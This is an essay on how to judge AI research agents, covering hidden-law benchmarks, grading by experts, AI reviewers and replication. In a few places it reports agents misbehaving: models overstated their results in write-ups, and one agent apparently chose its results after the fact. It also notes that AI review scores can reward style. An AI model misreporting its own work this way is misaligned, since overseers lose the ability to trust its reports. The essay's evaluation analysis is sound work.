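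A formula can fit the data without being the law that produced them. When Kabra and colleagues ran the equation-finding program PySR on NewtonBench, its formulas were numerically accurate in 74.5 per cent of tasks but had the right form in only 24.1 per cent. In one task about a damped oscillation, PySR added a sine term that the true law doesn't contain.

Requiring the right form avoids rewarding such formulas, but it can be too strict. An exponent of 2.02 instead of 2 counts as a complete failure, although a scientist with imperfect instruments might consider it a very good result. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) instead scores how well an agent predicts the results of experiments it hasn't seen. This is closer to how scientists test theories, and it works when nobody knows the true equation. But the new experiments have to differ enough from the old ones to expose a formula that merely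 fits the old data.

### What a known answer leaves out

In a hidden-law world, people have already chosen a question that has an answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that a limited number of experiments can solve every NewtonBench task if the measurements are perfect and the law belongs to a known family of formulas. A scientist studying a disease has no such guarantee. Adding tiny random errors to the measurements cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent, so scores from perfect data probably overstate how well an agent would do in a laboratory.

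Altered laws also make some useful knowledge a handicap. In one version of gravity, the force depends on only one of the two masses, so two bodies would not pull equally on each other. A good physicist might rule this law out immediately and fail the task. Zheng and colleagues label such laws so that other researchers can leave them out. MechHypoBench uses published mechanisms and the variables of real datasets. This keeps more scientific knowledge relevant, but its testers also know every answer.

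### Research that nobody has published

Unpublished research provides more realistic questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

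One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model was given. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, GPUs, web access and eventually six days to work.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, used hundreds of hours of processor time and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1.

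They objected mainly to the agents' scientific judgment. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't help, and concluded that no such signals would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found its experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact.

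More time would probably not have helped much. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents used less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating and thought a few minor results were interesting. The agents also gave up attractive claims when their tests failed.

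The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have judged a different approach harshly. The test also had only two questions. A second run on one of them, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in similar ways, so the first scaffold was probably not the main cause. The test shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but it would also help to know how a capable researcher new to the topic would do in the same six days.

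### Why these tests expire

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI judged models' work by a numerical score instead of using reviewers. It asked the models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 60 to 80, the models' methods would have raised it to 63 and 60.4. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

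Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores can't show whether newer models are more inventive. The newer models still didn't fully solve the task, which shows that having this information was not enough to make the method work as well as its inventors had.

Any test of this kind stops being useful once the answer is public, because models learn it in training and agents with web access can look it up. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is already public, so nobody can fairly give that question to next year's models. Testers can replace old questions with new unpublished ones, but then they have to work out whether a higher score means a better agent or an easier question. They also need authors who will share unfinished work and spend days grading the results.

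Hidden-law worlds stay useful as benchmarks for longer because testers can keep generating new laws. But NewtonBench's existing laws are also public, so a future model could learn them.

### Judging the papers

Peer reviewers can assess an agent's work without a prepared answer. The best-known example is The AI Scientist's workshop paper. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers. An acceptance means little, however, unless we also know how many attempts it took.

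Reviewers also often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Reviewers who see only the finished paper can easily miss that a result was picked from many attempts.

AI reviewers are cheaper than human reviewers, and some developers now use their scores as evidence of quality. In September 2026, AI reviewers scored papers by an AI system called ScientistTwo higher than papers by humans. The higher scores may reflect better research, but they may also reflect a writing style that language models prefer. Developers who use AI review scores to choose between versions of a system will tend to select for whatever those reviewers overrate.

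Such scores call for caution. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that a conference had rejected. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the experts' objections but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would recognise a good one.

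*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* found a related weakness in language models that grade answers. A grader that still had the original answer key after the evidence had changed could reward an agent for ignoring the change. Language models do much better on narrow questions. NewtonBench's judge only has to decide whether two equations are equivalent, and it agreed with people 98.3 per cent of the time. Whether a paper is important is a far less definite question.

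### Waiting for replication and use

Researchers could instead judge agents by what happens to their results later. If independent laboratories get the same result, it is probably true. If others build on it, it is probably useful. Experts who work with it may also recognise earlier versions of it that a quick search missed. These judgments come after the result, so a benchmark designer can't write them into an answer key.

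The main drawback is the delay. *Nature* took more than two years to correct the A-Lab paper, and by the time such a verdict arrives, the agent's base model may be long out of date. The delay can be much shorter in mathematics, where other researchers used OpenAI's zeta-function theorem within weeks. Attention is also a poor substitute for use, because people sometimes cite papers to dispute them. Most results never get a serious replication, so the ones that do are not a fair sample of an agent's work.

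These methods also differ in which of the four tests of a discovery they can apply:

| Method | Is it true? | Is it new to science? | Does it follow from the evidence? | Is it the agent's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-law world | Yes | No, the testers already know the law | Mostly, because guessing without data fails | Yes, unless the law has leaked |
| Unpublished research | Partly, since experts rarely repeat all the work | Partly, since experts know the field but already have one answer | Yes, if experts can see the data and records | Mostly, though people choose the question |
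| Review of papers | Weakly | Only as far as the reviewers know the literature | Weakly, from the paper alone | No |
| Replication and use | Yes, for results that people test | Often, as earlier work comes to light | No, because a lucky guess can replicate | No |

Hidden-law worlds come closest to measuring evidence-grounded accuracy, because the agent faces the same question under several laws. An agent that gives the right answer each time must be following the data. To check this with real research, testers would have to alter the data.

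To measure how often an agent's claims are true and new, testers could draw a random sample, have experts search for earlier versions of each claim, and pay independent groups to replicate the results. The experts who checked 102 statements by Kosmos did part of this. The full process would cost far more than using an AI reviewer, but the success rate would include the agent's failures and wouldn't depend on which results attracted attention.
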